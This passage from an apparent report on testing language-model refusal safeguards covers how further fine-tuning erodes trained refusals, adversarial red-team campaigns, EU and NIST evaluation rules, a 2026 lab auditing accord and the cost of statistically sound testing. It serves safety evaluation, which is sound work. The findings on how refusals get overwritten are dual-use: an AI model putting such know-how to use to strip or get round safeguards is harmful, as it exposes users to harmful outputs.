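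How a model learned to refuse also affects how well its refusals survive further training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B either on stock refusals or on answers that explained why the specific request was harmful. After further training, the share of harmful answers rose from 42% to 80% with the stock refusals and from 35% to 61% with the explanations. They argue that a model learns a stock refusal much as it would any fixed sentence, quickly and with little connection to the request, so later training easily overwrites it.

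This is a reason for concern about personality tuning, which teaches the model to repeat one fixed sentence. The comparison is imperfect, because latent adversarial training also trains the model to keep to that sentence while its activations are disturbed, which could make the change more durable. Merzouk and colleagues report no test after later fine-tuning, so an operator whose customers fine-tune their models should run one before relying on the method. Better refusals don't remove the need for this test, since the Mistral model trained with the improved method still ended at 71.3%.

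### What official bodies and laboratories do now

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the plan. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is optional because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026. The code's safety chapter applies to developers of models that pose systemic risks, so a team that patches an 8-billion-parameter open model would normally fall outside it.

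Developers who sign the code must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists two exceptions: the developer has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or the developer can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's activations and the version with the fewest safety measures. That version could serve as the vulnerable control for adversarial campaigns. The Institute also notes that the code expects tests to match the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model.

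METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers developers a template for meeting the code (METR, 2025). Its sections on whether safety measures work, monitoring after release and updating the safety report correspond to the later stages of the plan. Under the code, developers choose the number of requests and the tolerable failure rate.

In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, and each document covers a different part of the problem. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In a second document, NIST recommends statistical models that often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods, and demonstrates them on 22 language models and three tests of ability. NIST's *Guidelines*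 (2024) lists a draft on the deliberate misuse of powerful models.

NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, much like a sealed test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it begins with models that handle both images and text. Refusal testing has less official support. A July 2026 good-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out refusal tests, other tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results.

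Laboratories publish a lot about their safety tests, but they often omit the numbers a reader needs to calculate a bound. In the nine public disclosures about leading models that Kaur reviewed, only one result included both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly related requests succeed or fail together. Kaur's reporting template includes these figures, the unit of counting, the success rates of control campaigns, and the claim that the result supports. A laboratory already has most of this information when it finishes a test.

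Outside auditing may soon become more common. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

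Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline. Auditors would be doing the independent stage of the plan if they wrote new requests and tried to break the model, but not if they only checked that the company followed its own procedures. Either way, the accord doesn't help an operator that patches an open model itself.

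### Does testing cancel the savings?

One objection is that a method that takes minutes loses its appeal if testing it takes weeks, and testing does take much longer. Before release, the 1% level requires about 90 hours of reading: 20 for the sealed test, 48 for the held-out families and 20 for the outside group. Three campaigns of two working days each add 48 hours, and human-run control campaigns could take several times as long.

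The amount of testing depends on the claim, not on how the team built the model. The older form of latent adversarial training, with its 170,000 prompts, would need the same sealed test to support a claim of 1%, so the method that takes ten minutes per run still needs less data and computing time. Its short runs also make one stage easier. A team can retune a model 29 times in about five hours, which would take a month with a method that needs a day per run.

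A team can also run a smaller test and make a weaker claim. Two people can read 60 answers in an hour, and if the requests are independent and none of the answers is harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is just under 5%. That may be enough for an internal tool that receives ten harmful requests a year, because even at 5% it would give one harmful answer every two years on average. It isn't enough for a public service, because the operator would be saving money by leaving the risk to its users.

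The objection is strongest for the one-shot patch, which a company might apply to a thousand customers' models a month. Reading 600 answers from each model would be impractical. The company could instead run an automated check of 46 requests on every model, or 46,000 answers a month, to catch repairs that plainly didn't work, and then give the full test to a few models chosen at random. The other models would be released with much weaker evidence, and the company should tell its customers so.
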